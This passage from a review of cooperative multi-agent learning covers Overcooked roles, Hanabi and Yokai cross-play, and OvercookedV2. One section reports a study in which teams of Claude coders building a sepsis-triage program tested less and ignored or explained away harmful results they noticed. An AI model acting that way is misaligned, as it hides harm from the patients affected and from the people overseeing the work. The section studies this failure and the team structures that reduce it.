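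Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Who is Helping Whom?*, call these required and non-required cooperation. They argue that when cooperation is not required, a team's score is a poor measure of it, and propose counting how often one player's action makes a teammate's later action possible. Putting an onion on a counter counts if the partner picks it up and it ends up in a soup, but passing the same onion back and forth does not.

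Mao and Perrault trained agents with the same method in both kitchens. In Asymmetric Advantages, the team delivered an average of 6.8 soups. One agent chose to load onions about 69 per cent of the time and also did the later steps, while its partner chose to wait 72 per cent of the time. The two agents never passed anything across a counter. When each played alone, one delivered four soups and the other delivered two. Mao and Perrault describe the pair as one worker and one idler, but the team delivered more than either agent alone, so the idler probably contributed something.

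In Forced Coordination, the team delivered 7.57 soups on average. Neither agent delivered any alone, because the layout makes that impossible. The team's score is the evidence of cooperation, since every soup required the players to pass items to each other.

An agent that has learned one of these roles may be useless in the other. In Forced Coordination, for example, an agent trained only beside the dispensers has never filled a pot or served a soup. Carroll and colleagues found that swapping the starting positions of an agent and a simulated human partner affected scores most in layouts such as these two. Some of the difference in scores may arise because one side is harder to play.

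Roles learned in training can fail with a new partner even if every agent stays on its own side. Suppose two training runs in Asymmetric Advantages each produce a worker and an idler, with the worker on the left in one run and on the right in the other. Pairing the two idlers could result in almost no cooking, although both original teams scored well.

### Rewarding useful influence

Some divisions of labour are hard to discover from the team's score alone. Sheng and Paleja (2026), in *Beyond Partner Diversity*, studied a kitchen called Pipeline, where an onion reaches a pot only after players pass it along a chain. With three players, two standard learning methods earned 68 and 63 per cent less than a simple hand-written passing strategy. The first player in the chain has to learn that putting down an onion is useful because of what teammates do several steps later.

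Sheng and Paleja's method, influence-based team steering, rewards actions that make a teammate's follow-up more likely. At each step, the program identifies the action expected to change the positions of players and objects most. One predictor estimates the probability that a teammate will take that action within four steps, and a second makes the same estimate with the agent's latest action as an added input. If the first estimate is 0.2 and the second is 0.5, the agent receives 0.3 for that teammate. The program ignores decreases, averages over all teammates and adds a scaled version of the result to the agent's reward. This signal measures an action's effect on what teammates do, which may not help the team, whereas COMA measures the action's effect on the team's expected reward.

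The method trains five teams with this reward and a bonus for behaving differently from other teams. It then trains a network to recognise which team the last 20 steps of a game most resemble. Finally, a new agent trains with members of the five teams and earns a bonus when play becomes more like that of the higher-scoring teams. An agent trained in one position encounters too few of the situations that arise in the others, so a separate agent learns each position and a single policy learns to imitate them all.

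Sheng and Paleja tested the method in Forced Coordination, Pipeline and Asymmetric Advantages, with teams of two and three. They mainly compared it with MEP and GAMMA, which train an agent with varied simulated partners. In simulation, the method scored 231.7 in two-player Pipeline against 198.8 for MEP, and 148.3 against 126.6 with three players. In two-player Asymmetric Advantages, where rewards are easier to find, ordinary self-play did best, with 800.9 against 775.7.

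Thirty people also took part. Ten each played with an agent, and the other 20 played in pairs with an agent as a third teammate. The statistically significant differences were in two kitchens.

| Kitchen and team | Influence-based steering | MEP | GAMMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline, one person and one agent | 251.4 | 217.0 | 173.7 |
| Forced Coordination, two people and one agent | 479.1 | 435.1 | 423.0 |

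These are four of the 12 comparisons that Sheng and Paleja planned, each based on only ten teams. The results suggest that the method helps when a task depends on a chain of handovers, but they are weak evidence of a general advantage. Influence rewards alone did not always help in training either. In three-player Cramped Room, agents trained with these rewards averaged 432 or 453 points, depending on the learning algorithm, compared with 504 for ordinary self-play.

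### Responsibility in teams of language models

Teams of language models can also neglect work that all members are responsible for. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of copies of the same Claude model. In two software tasks, a manager divided the work among eight coders.

One task was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. The program had to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient, but no program could meet both requirements. Of 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so to meet the first it had to treat at least 27 people at $4,000 each. Even if it discharged the other 73 at $500 each, the average would be $1,445.

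With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for programs written by teams than for programs written by a single agent. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 but 1 to 5 points for two other models. In the second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the other models. A model's gap on one task therefore poorly predicted its gap on the other.

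Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem to someone else. Each coder worked on its own part. Teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program, and when their agents noticed harmful results, they were more likely to ignore them, explain them away or leave them to others. Across the models, single agents had a 24.1-point advantage, which shrank to 3.9 points after the researchers adjusted for whether anyone had tested the program, found harm and tried to fix it.

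That adjustment does not prove cause, and the language model that labelled the transcripts had access to each run's outcome beforehand. The experiments with different team structures are stronger evidence. Appointing one coder as safety lead, with authority to change any file, raised the share of sepsis cases caught by an average of 26.4 percentage points. A safety document written by the manager raised it by 15.2 points, and using both raised it by 31.8. Neither telling every coder that they were personally responsible for safety nor having coders review one another's work reliably closed the gap.

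On the news task, the lead and the document worked best together, but differences in checking and fixing consistently explained the gap for only one model. The researchers also had teams of 11 or 12 agents write consulting proposals, some for ethically dubious clients. With Opus 4.1, teams' proposals received lower ethics ratings than a single agent's, but adding an independent ethics lead raised the teams' ratings above the single agent's.

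As in shared-reward games, the agents in these tasks work towards a common result, but they did not learn their roles from a shared score. A lazy agent in Fetch stops working because of the rewards it received in training, while a coder may overlook a fault because the manager assigned it a different part of the program. The instructions also contained two conflicting goals, with no guidance on how to weigh them. A team that missed more sepsis cases usually saved money, so a lower safety score did not necessarily mean its members had coordinated badly.

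## Cross-play experiments in Hanabi

Hanabi teams that train together can average more than 24 points. In cross-play, agents from 2020 lost nearly all of that score. The best recent agents lose almost none of it, provided that both players were trained with the same method.

### Reading a cross-play matrix

Suppose a researcher trains three two-player agents, A, B and C, with the same method but different random seeds. A and B happen to learn similar codes, while C learns a different one. Each agent then plays several thousand games with a copy of itself and with each of the others, in both seats. The average scores, invented for this example, form a cross-play matrix.

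| | A plays second | B plays second | C plays second |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A plays first** | 24 | 22 | 3 |
| **B plays first** | 21 | 24 | 2 |
| **C plays first** | 4 | 2 | 24 |

The average self-play score, taken from the diagonal, is 24. The other six entries are cross-play scores and average (22 + 3 + 21 + 2 + 4 + 2)/6 = 9, so the gap between self-play and cross-play is 15 points. No pair scores close to 9, because A and B score 21 or 22 together and C scores at most 4 with either of them.

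The six cross-play scores are also weaker evidence than six separate experiments. C takes part in four of them, so one unusual training run can pull down the average. Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, point out that the usual margin of error ignores this overlap. They propose using each agent in only one pair, so that 12 agents yield six independent results instead of 132 overlapping ones. This takes a lot of training. A single two-player run took them more than 40 hours, and they fell back on the usual formula for their own main Hanabi results.

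### Other-play and card prediction

The experiment in which separately trained agents averaged 2.52 points was part of a larger comparison. Hu and colleagues trained 12 agents with the Simplified Action Decoder, using three seeds for each of four network designs. Each design had one or two ordinary layers before the memory layers, with or without a connection that bypassed the memory.

They then trained 12 more agents with each of three variants. One added other-play, which shuffles the card colours separately for each player. Another added an auxiliary task, in which the agent learns to predict whether a card is playable, can be discarded or is still unknown. The third combined the two. Every pair of agents from the same method played 10,000 games.

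| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play | Cross-play without the worst agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified Action Decoder | 23.97 | 2.52 | 3.02 |
| with other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 | 18.28 |
| with card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 | 21.09 |
| with both | 24.06 | 22.07 | 22.49 |

Neither addition noticeably lowered self-play scores. Card prediction raised cross-play scores even more than other-play did, although it does not address symmetries. Hu and colleagues think it encourages agents to act on grounded information and on predictions they are confident about. Leaving out the worst of the 12 other-play agents raised the average by almost three points, as the last column shows.

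Other-play agents with the simplest network design cooperated almost perfectly with one another, but scores fell as the networks became more complex and the agents found more varied strategies.

For their trial with people, Hu and colleagues used an older self-play agent that scored 23.99 with itself and 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in their seed. Three differences help explain why the 20.99 is so much higher than the 2.52. The researchers had picked this agent for its cross-play scores, it had probably learned card prediction as well, and its partners shared its network design, whereas the 12 agents in the main experiment did not share one. The gap between self-play and cross-play scores therefore depends partly on how much researchers vary the partners, and cross-play scores from different papers are only roughly comparable.

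A later experiment did not reproduce the benefit of other-play. Yu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity*, trained ten agents per method, varying only the seed. Their Simplified Action Decoder agents averaged 14.12 in cross-play without other-play and 11.35 with it, and two other learning methods also did worse with it. Yu and colleagues do not explain why, but they gave every method the same amount of training, which may have been too little for other-play because shuffling the colours makes the game harder to learn.

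Agents can score well in cross-play without agreeing on what signals mean. Hu and colleagues also trained two separate populations of four agents, with the members of each population playing one another. Agents averaged about 23.5 points within their own population and about 20 with the other one. The two populations used colour hints quite differently, but they seldom gave such hints, so the disagreement rarely lost them points.

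### Off-belief learning and k-level reasoning

Off-belief learning, which at first ignores what a partner's past choices might imply, closed most of the remaining gap between self-play and cross-play scores. Its fourth-level agents averaged 24.10 in self-play and 23.76 in cross-play with two players, and 23.38 and 23.02 with three. Forkel and colleagues later rebuilt the method around a different learning algorithm and got higher scores. Their sixth-level agents averaged 24.35 in self-play and 24.30 in cross-play with two players, and their fourth-level agents averaged 24.48 and 24.47 with three.

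K-level reasoning is an older idea that also starts from a player who moves at random. A level-1 agent learns the best response to the random player, a level-2 agent learns the best response to the level-1 agent, and so on. The level-1 agent can rely only on what hints literally identify, and the level-2 agent can then learn to give hints that help the level-1 agent. As with off-belief learning, separate training runs should in principle produce compatible agents.

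The method failed when Hu and colleagues tried it. They trained ten levels, one after another, and the cross-play score peaked at 6.87 points at level 9, then dropped to 2.05 at level 10. They also tried a cognitive hierarchy, in which each level plays with all the levels below it. Training five levels took several days, and the cross-play score never averaged more than 2.48. On the same hardware, the Simplified Action Decoder reached 23 points in self-play in less than 20 hours.

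Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*, made the method work by training all the levels at once. Each level ran on its own machine and regularly fetched the latest version of the level below. After 24 hours, the level-5 agents averaged 22.29 in self-play and 22.14 in cross-play. They also trained an agent alongside the hierarchy to play well with every level, especially the top two. This agent averaged 23.40 in self-play and 23.29 in cross-play.

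To see what had changed, they paired each level-5 agent with the level-4 agent it had learned from and then with level-4 agents from other runs.

| | Score with its own level 4 | Score with another run's level 4 | Games lost on lives with its own | Games lost on lives with another's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levels trained in turn | 22.77 | 17.04 | 0.4% | 19.8% |
| Levels trained together | 23.47 | 23.16 | 0.4% | 0.6% |

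When the levels are trained one after another, the level-5 agent trains only with a fixed level-4 agent. It learns that agent's quirks, and the next level learns the quirks of both. When the level-5 agent plays with a level-4 agent from another run, it ends up in situations that it never met in training. In more than 90 per cent of the games that these agents lost by running out of lives, they had rated the fatal play as good and the safe alternatives as bad.

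When the levels train together, every agent starts by playing almost at random and keeps changing. The level above therefore sees a wider range of situations and can infer little from any one action. Cui and colleagues checked this by training networks to predict hidden cards from the play of level-1 agents. The predictions were less certain when a network learned from ten snapshots of an agent taken during training than when it learned from the finished agent alone.

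But Cui and colleagues also trained the levels in turn, as Hu and colleagues had done, and reached 17.17 in cross-play, more than twice the earlier best. Some of the original failure must therefore have come from details of the implementation other than timing.

### Adding randomness

Forkel and colleagues found that an ordinary self-play learner can match these specialised methods if it plays randomly enough during training. Many learners already receive a small bonus for randomness, which keeps them exploring. The bonus is α times the entropy of the policy,

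Ent = −Σₐ π(a | τ) log π(a | τ),

which is zero when the agent always takes the same action and highest when it chooses among all its actions with equal probability. Researchers usually keep the coefficient α small. In earlier work on Overcooked, for example, it was at most 0.1 and sometimes as low as 0.005.

A small game shows why a larger value helps. Two players choose at the same time from three actions.

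| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Action 1** | 2 | −2 | 1 |
| **Action 2** | −2 | 2 | 1 |
| **Action 3** | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Agents trained by self-play learn one of the two ways to earn 2. When agents from different runs are paired, they earn 2 or −2 with equal probability, for an average of 0. But with a partner who chooses at random, actions 1 and 2 earn an average of 1/3 each, while action 3 earns 1 whatever the partner does. A learner whose partner is random enough therefore learns to prefer action 3. In Forkel and colleagues' experiments, this switch happened when α was between 1.0 and 1.2. After training, the agent always takes its most probable action.

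The same caution kept learners away from the 11-point outcome in the climbing game. It was a drawback there, where the two players learned together, but it helps players who learn separately.

Forkel and colleagues prove that every Dec-POMDP has a threshold for α above which learning leads to the same joint policy from any starting point, and that this policy treats symmetrical options alike. The theorem covers an idealised learner that stores separate probabilities for every possible history and follows the exact gradient in infinitely small steps. An earlier version of the paper extended the theorem to learners that, like real ones, take larger steps based on noisy estimates. Forkel and colleagues withdrew this extension after finding a mistake in its proof, but they still expect the result to hold.

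The researchers tried ten values of α in Hanabi, then trained new agents with the best one so that a lucky run could not inflate the result. The table compares agents with the same network design. The higher value of α is 0.05, or 0.08 for five players.

| Players | Self-play, α = 0.01 | Cross-play, α = 0.01 | Self-play, higher α | Cross-play, higher α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.51 | 15.45 | 24.48 | 24.45 |
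| 3 | 24.76 | 3.57 | 24.48 | 24.28 |
| 4 | 24.59 | 0.31 | 24.34 | 24.10 |
| 5 | 24.09 | 0.32 | 23.32 | 21.27 |

A second network design, which processes public and private information separately, raised the five-player cross-play score to 23.59. With two players, separately trained agents now score within about 0.2 points of the best recorded self-play result. Private codes therefore seem to add very little to the score in two-player Hanabi, even though self-play agents keep developing them.

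In *The Yōkai Learning Environment*, Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues (2025) describe cross-play between seeds in Hanabi as close to perfect. They credit this result to Forkel and colleagues and to R3D2, the agent that Sudhakar and colleagues introduced in *A Generalist Hanabi Agent* to play in teams of different sizes.

Cross-play also depends on other settings, such as λ, which controls how much the learner relies on its own estimates of future reward. With α at 0.05 and λ at 0.9, a set of four two-player agents averaged 24.47 in self-play and 24.48 in cross-play. With λ at 0.8, self-play rose slightly to 24.51, but cross-play fell to 16.18. A designer who looked only at self-play scores would have chosen the worse setting. Agents trained with different values of α were compatible only when both values were high and close together, so designers who agreed only to "use plenty of randomness"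 might still train incompatible agents.

Yu and colleagues had earlier found a smaller benefit from randomness. In the last fifth of training, they replaced 20 per cent of the partner's actions with random ones. Cross-play scores between seeds rose for all three learning methods, by 0.6 to 3.7 points.

Too much randomness can also rule out good strategies that depend on a reliable partner. Forkel and colleagues tested a version of the Cat and Dog game in which Alice loses 8 points for removing the wall and gets 1 point for ending the game. Removing the wall is still best for strangers, with a net reward of 2 points. But at the level of randomness needed to stop the agents from inventing light codes, Bob names the wrong animal so often that Alice ends the game instead. When the penalty for removing the wall was only 3 points, the agents learned to remove it.

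### A different card game

Ruhdorfer and colleagues argue that Hanabi has become too easy for its scores to distinguish between methods, and propose the card game Yokai as a harder test. Players must group face-down cards by colour. On each turn, a player privately looks at two cards, moves one card, and then either turns over a hint card or places one on a card in the layout.

Yokai differs from Hanabi in ways that make a partner harder to follow. The cards keep moving, so players have to track what they and their partners know about each one. A hint card can show several colours, and a player may place it on a card that has none of them, whereas a Hanabi hint is always true. Players also decide when to end the game, and a team can score more by ending it early because an unturned hint card is worth 5 points and a correctly placed one is worth 1. The team loses if the cards are not fully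 sorted when the game ends.

The simplest version has two players, nine cards, three colours and four hint cards. A team that uses all its hints correctly and never stops early scores 4. To score the maximum of 20, a team would have to end the game before looking at any card. Ruhdorfer and colleagues trained 12 agents per method and gave them a memory aid that kept showing the colour of every card they had already seen.

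| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play | 7.5 | 1.6 |
| High entropy | 7.5 | 4.1 |
| Other-play | 6.6 | 4.8 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 4.5 | 2.8 |

Five people who played 25 games averaged 5.7, more than any method scored in cross-play, though the sample was small. Much of the agents' loss came from stopping at the wrong time. When ordinary self-play agents ended a game early, they won 92 per cent of the time with their own partner and 50 per cent with a new one. For other-play agents the figures were 93 and 83 per cent.

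The methods also rank differently in Hanabi and Yokai. In Hanabi, high entropy comes first, followed by off-belief learning and then other-play. In Yokai, other-play comes first, followed by high entropy and then off-belief learning. Off-belief learning requires inferring hidden cards from hints that may be false. Forkel and colleagues found that high entropy closed the gap in Yokai only when the agents had become too random to learn the game.

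Other-play did well only because its designers knew which symmetries to use. The colours can be swapped and the whole layout can be rotated, and agents may settle on habits such as always gathering the blue cards in one corner. Other-play averaged 2.1 in cross-play with colour symmetries alone, which are all that Hanabi needs, and 4.8 with either rotations alone or both kinds of symmetry.

No method tested so far has succeeded on harder versions of Yokai. With three players, the high-entropy agents learned to end the game on the first turn. They scored 0.9 with both their own partners and new ones, so there was no gap between their self-play and cross-play scores, even though the strategy was useless. Other-play without the memory aid scored zero even in self-play, as did ordinary self-play with 16 cards.

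### Partners made by other methods

All the cross-play scores so far come from pairs of agents produced by the same method. In *Evaluating the Rainbow DQN Agent in Hanabi with Unseen Partners*, Canaan, Togelius and colleagues (2020) were among the first to test whether agents that score well in such pairs also score well with other partners. They chose Rainbow, one of the two learning agents in Bard and colleagues' original comparison, because separate runs of it seemed to play well together. This is the cross-play matrix for their five runs under strict scoring. Each pair has one score, averaged over who went first.

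| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Run 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Run 1** | 17.79 | 19.01 | 18.30 | 19.11 | 18.93 |
| **Run 2** | 19.01 | 18.95 | 18.31 | 19.22 | 18.49 |
| **Run 3** | 18.30 | 18.31 | 18.13 | 19.33 | 18.74 |
| **Run 4** | 19.11 | 19.22 | 19.33 | 19.19 | 18.53 |
| **Run 5** | 18.93 | 18.49 | 18.74 | 18.53 | 18.70 |

The average score is 18.80 in cross-play, slightly higher than the 18.55 in self-play. Run 1, the weakest, scored higher with every other run than with a copy of itself.

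Canaan and colleagues then paired the same five agents with simple rule-based programs inspired by human play. Such a program might play any card it knows to be safe, give a hint about a playable card if it has no safe play, and discard if it can do neither. The five competent programs averaged 14.8 points with one another, although several people had designed them. The Rainbow agents averaged 5.9 with these five. Strict scoring makes the drop look larger, but such low averages also mean the pairs lost many games outright.

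Rainbow agents trained with the programs scored better with them than with copies of themselves. An agent that practised with all of them, plus two deliberately bad ones, averaged 14.5 with the competent five but 5.6 with its own copy. An agent that practised only with a program called IGGI scored 11.0 with it and 0.4 with its own copy. IGGI plays a card only when it is certain the card will fit, so a careless hint never does harm. The agent probably learned to treat every hint as a signal to play a card but not to avoid giving misleading hints.

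Off-belief learning shows a similar pattern. In *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Evolving Games*, Hui, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested several methods in two-player Hanabi, first by pairing agents trained by the same method from different random seeds, then by pairing agents with 40 others from four self-play methods. Their own method, ScaPT, trains an agent with a population of varied partners, as MEP does.

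| Training method | With other seeds of the same method | With 40 self-play agents |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 3.96 | 7.68 |
| Other-play | 14.94 | 13.48 |
| Off-belief learning | 23.80 | 3.80 |
| MEP | 20.09 | 15.64 |
| ScaPT | 20.77 | 15.95 |

Off-belief learning had the highest score when agents from different training seeds played together, and the lowest when its agents played with the self-play agents. Hui and colleagues conclude that it lacks a genuine ability to coordinate with strangers. That conclusion goes too far, because zero-shot coordination assumes partners designed to play with strangers, and self-play agents are not. An agent that takes a self-play agent's hints at face value will often misread them, and the self-play agent will misread its hints.

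Results were less extreme with partners that had more regular habits. Cui and colleagues trained a Color Bot and a Rank Bot, which mostly signal playable cards by naming the colour or the rank. Fourth-level off-belief agents averaged 21.78 with Color Bot and 14.46 with Rank Bot, while the best k-level agent averaged 17.62 and 17.01. Off-belief learning also scored higher than the k-level method when agents from different seeds were paired. Other-play agents averaged 21.77 across seeds in the same comparison, but only 4.05 with Color Bot.

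To explain such differences, Yu and colleagues propose that an agent does well with a new partner to the extent that this partner behaves like the one it trained with. They let the agent play with the new partner and measured how often the training partner would have made the same move. Across 900 pairings of 30 self-play agents, this share rose almost linearly with the score, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.91. Causation may partly run the other way, because a game that goes badly leads to unusual positions, where any two policies are more likely to differ. But the explanation fits the other results. Agents trained by one method from different seeds score well together when the method reliably produces similar agents, whatever those agents are like.

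High cross-play scores between seeds are therefore good evidence that a method does not depend on luck in training, which may be enough for designers who can agree on the method beforehand. But the Rainbow and off-belief results show that these scores are a poor guide to how well a method's agents will play with partners that were not trained with it. A low score is more informative, and Hu and colleagues treat good cross-play as a necessary condition for playing well with people. For artificial partners, this is only a rule of thumb, since Hui and colleagues' self-play agents did better with agents from a mixture of methods than with other seeds of their own.

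The Rainbow agents remember nothing before the last move, so they could not have recognised an unfamiliar style of play and adjusted to it. Because no fixed way of playing suits every partner, *Towards Few-shot Coordination* (2023), by Nekoei and colleagues, returns to the ad hoc challenge in Hanabi. According to the *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, the 2023 paper urges researchers to study how agents adapt to a new partner from a little experience, as well as how well they play at first meeting.

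## Cross-play experiments in Overcooked

Agents from different training runs can fail together because their conventions clash, as when two Hanabi agents give the same hint different meanings. They can also fail when one agent leads the other into situations it never met in training. Cui and colleagues found that many of their Hanabi agents lost games with new partners in this second way. Gessler and colleagues argue that most failures in Overcooked also happen this way, and that the original game is therefore a poor test of zero-shot coordination.

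### The Button Game

Gessler and colleagues separate the two causes with a small variant of the Cat and Dog game. Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons, numbered from 0. There are twice as many light bulbs as buttons, and pressing button *a* lights bulb 2*a* if the animal is a cat and bulb 2*a* + 1 if it is a dog. Bob sees which bulb is lit and guesses the animal. The team gains 10 points if he is right and loses 10 if he is wrong.

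An even-numbered bulb always means a cat and an odd-numbered bulb always means a dog, whichever button Alice presses. The players don't need to agree on what the signals mean, because the rules fix every meaning.

Gessler and colleagues used self-play to train ten pairs of agents, each made up of an Alice and a Bob. Each pair played perfectly together, but Bobs often guessed wrong with an Alice from another pair. For example, if an Alice learns always to press button 0, her Bob sees only bulbs 0 and 1 light up in training. If he then plays with an Alice who presses button 2, bulb 4 or 5 lights up, and he hasn't learned how to respond to either.

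The researchers also trained a Bob with an Alice who pressed buttons at random. This Bob saw every bulb in training and scored 10 with every Alice. The same training would not work in the Cat and Dog game, where "light on" can mean either animal and more practice with varied partners cannot teach Bob which one a stranger means.

### State augmentation

Gessler and colleagues began to suspect a similar problem in Overcooked when they tried Carroll and colleagues' agents in an online demonstration. In Cramped Room, if a person leaves plates on several counters, the agents may stand in a corner or keep putting down and picking up the same onion, even though they can do every step of the recipe.

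*PopGen* (2026) reports a starker case, in which self-play agents were paired with partners that do only part of the work. An agent needs no prior agreement to see what such a partner has left undone. One partner plates and serves soup but never fetches an onion. Over 50 games with it, the self-play agents put no onions in the pot. Another partner fills the pot but does not start it cooking. With that partner, the self-play agents fetched a dish about 22 times per game but never started the pot themselves.

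To measure how much unfamiliar situations matter, Gessler and colleagues trained ten agents by ordinary self-play in each of the five original kitchens, and ten more with a method they call state augmentation, which has ten rounds. At the start of each round, every pair of agents plays some games together, and the program saves every tenth position in a shared pool. Each agent then trains with copies of itself again, but its games start from positions drawn at random from the pool. The agents thus practise continuing from positions that other pairs created, without training with a different partner. Both groups trained for the same number of steps, and each pair then played 500 test games.

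| Kitchen | Self-play score, ordinary training | Cross-play score, ordinary training | Self-play score, augmented | Cross-play score, augmented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |

With ordinary training, agents in Cramped Room and Asymmetric Advantages scored almost as well with unfamiliar partners as with their own copies. In Forced Coordination, some unfamiliar pairs averaged less than one delivery per game, while others did as well as agents playing with their own copies. State augmentation removed nearly all of the gap between self-play and cross-play scores in that layout. It also ended the complete failures in Counter Circuit and Coordination Ring, but gaps of 44 points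 in Counter Circuit and 71 in Coordination Ring remained.

Part of the remaining gap between self-play and cross-play scores is a side effect of better self-play. In Coordination Ring, some of the augmented agents found a faster way of working that earned about 300 points with their own copies, which raised the self-play average. The augmented agents' cross-play score of 198 is only 16 points below the ordinary agents' self-play score. In Counter Circuit, the difference is 23 points.

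The remaining failures could come from either unfamiliar positions or conflicting strategies. Counter Circuit is the largest of the five kitchens, so saving every tenth position may still have missed many situations. In Coordination Ring, two cooks who prefer opposite directions round the loop will block each other however many positions they have practised. Gessler and colleagues think this kitchen has two equally good strategies, but they attribute the failures there to the unfamiliar positions that arise when cooks with different strategies play together.

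The ten augmented agents were no longer fully independent, because they all drew on one pool of positions, and the researchers tested them only with one another. The pool could have given them a shared convention. If most of the saved positions in Coordination Ring happened to have both cooks heading clockwise, for example, agents that started from them might all come to prefer that direction. Gessler and colleagues argue that the agents could not have formed shared conventions because no two of them ever trained together. Pairing the agents with others from a separate pool would have tested whether the positions had this effect.

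### What the original kitchens measure

Gessler and colleagues conclude that the original Overcooked is not a suitable benchmark for zero-shot coordination. Their evidence is strongest for the two kitchens where self-play agents already cooperate with unfamiliar partners, and for Forced Coordination, where state augmentation nearly closed the gap. It is weaker for Counter Circuit, where state augmentation closed 58 per cent of the gap, and Coordination Ring, where it closed 40 per cent.

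Forkel and colleagues instead attribute the failures to clashing conventions. They trained ordinary self-play agents in the same five kitchens with increasingly large bonuses for randomness. As in Hanabi, the gap between self-play and cross-play scores eventually closed. In some kitchens, cross-play scores were still rising at a bonus coefficient of 0.50, ten times the value that worked best in two-player Hanabi.

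However, a more random partner also takes an agent into a wider range of situations, so the result fits both explanations. State augmentation is more informative because it changes the starting state of games without changing the partner.

A third set of results suggests that the gap is not a fixed property of these kitchens. In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained ten self-play agents per kitchen as a baseline for their method, which adds training partners that have learned to avoid certain positions.

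| Kitchen | Self-play score, ordinary training | Cross-play score, ordinary training | Self-play score, state blocking | Cross-play score, state blocking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 253 | 187 | 257 | 256 |
| Forced Coordination | 200 | 10 | 193 | 160 |
| Counter Circuit | 158 | 32 | 246 | 168 |
| Coordination Ring | 287 | 41 | 333 | 316 |

In self-play, Kang and colleagues' ordinary agents score close to Gessler and colleagues' in three of the four kitchens, but their cross-play scores are much lower. In Forced Coordination, agents that had not trained together averaged 10 points, or one soup every two games. Even in Cramped Room, the gap between self-play and cross-play is 66 points, compared with 2 in Gessler and colleagues' results. Kang and colleagues used a smaller bonus for randomness (0.01 instead of 0.04), trained for longer and gave their agents a memory. Any of these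 choices might explain the difference, but nobody seems to have tested them separately.

Kang and colleagues attribute the low scores to clashing conventions. Their method cannot confirm this, because partners that take unusual routes expose an agent to new habits and new positions at once. Still, agents trained with the same method can nearly solve Coordination Ring, where the gap is only 17 points. In Counter Circuit, state blocking has a larger gap than state augmentation (78 points against 44) but a higher cross-play score, so comparing only the gaps would misidentify which agents work better with strangers.

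Together, these experiments support a narrower conclusion than Gessler and colleagues draw. A good cross-play score in the original kitchens is not evidence that a method can handle clashing conventions, because broad practice may be enough to produce one. But the experiments do not show that conventions are unimportant in those kitchens, especially in Coordination Ring. Gessler and colleagues think the original game has been a demanding test of ad hoc teamwork, where partners differ more in skill and strategy than agents from a single training method do.

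### Why a visible and predictable kitchen is a weak test

Gessler and colleagues also object to the original game on theoretical grounds. Its kitchens are deterministic, meaning that the same actions from the same starting position always lead to the same result. A team that trains together can therefore do as well as possible by memorising a list of moves for each player, such as "left at step 1, interact at step 2". Neither player needs to look at the kitchen or at the other player, so the lists would work equally well if part of the kitchen were hidden.

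A fixed list of moves is useless with a stranger, whose actions are unpredictable even if the kitchen is predictable. Overcooked's more important limitation as a test of play with strangers is that both players see everything, so they never need to signal to each other, and a player whose actions stop fitting the partner's can replan.

*Fixing Incomplete Value Function Decomposition for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that players can complete the original Overcooked tasks while acting fairly independently, although good coordination makes them faster. The paper suggests that this is why value-decomposition networks, which cannot represent strong dependence between players' choices, do relatively well in the game.

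### OvercookedV2

Gessler and colleagues built a new version of the game, OvercookedV2, to make coordination necessary. Each cook starts in a random position and sees only the squares within a set distance, which was two squares in every direction in their main tests. The game has several ingredients and chooses a recipe at random from a list. An indicator block displays the recipe, but only nearby cooks can see it.

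In the original kitchens, self-play agents with a new network design that included a memory scored at least as well with a limited view as earlier agents had with a full one. The difficulty comes from giving one cook information that the other needs, not from limiting the view alone.

A cook can pass on the recipe by inventing a signal, such as leaving an onion on a particular counter. Some kitchens also have a button that briefly displays the recipe but deducts points. Pressing it is a grounded signal, like removing the wall in the Cat and Dog game.

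Gessler and colleagues designed three classes of layout, each with a simple and a harder version. In all of them, one cook can see the recipe and the other needs to know it.

- In Grounded Coordination, the informed cook can press the button, and with a stranger it should.
- In Test-Time Protocol Formation, there is no button, but the game signals when a delivery is correct. The cooks have to work out a code during play.
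- In Demo Cook, there is neither a button nor a delivery signal. The informed cook can show the recipe by starting to make it, since the ingredients it puts in the pot reveal which soup is wanted.

Strangers could succeed in Test-Time Protocol Formation by working out a code as they play. For example, the informed cook might put an onion on the counter, and its partner has to guess whether this means onion soup or the other recipe. If the partner delivers a soup and the game signals success, both cooks know that the onion means the recipe just delivered. If there is no signal, they know it means the other one. Either way, they have a working code after one delivery and at most one mistake. Only a policy that takes earlier events in the game into account can do this.

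In these tests, a correct soup earned 20 points and a wrong one lost 20. With two equally likely recipes, a cook that ignores its partner and guesses averages zero, the same as one that serves nothing, so a negative score is worse than either.

Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, looked for signs that the redesign had worked. They trained agents with standard methods and estimated whether adding one agent's observations and history to its partner's improved predictions of the partner's next action. They found that it did in one of the five original kitchens and nine of 11 OvercookedV2 layouts.

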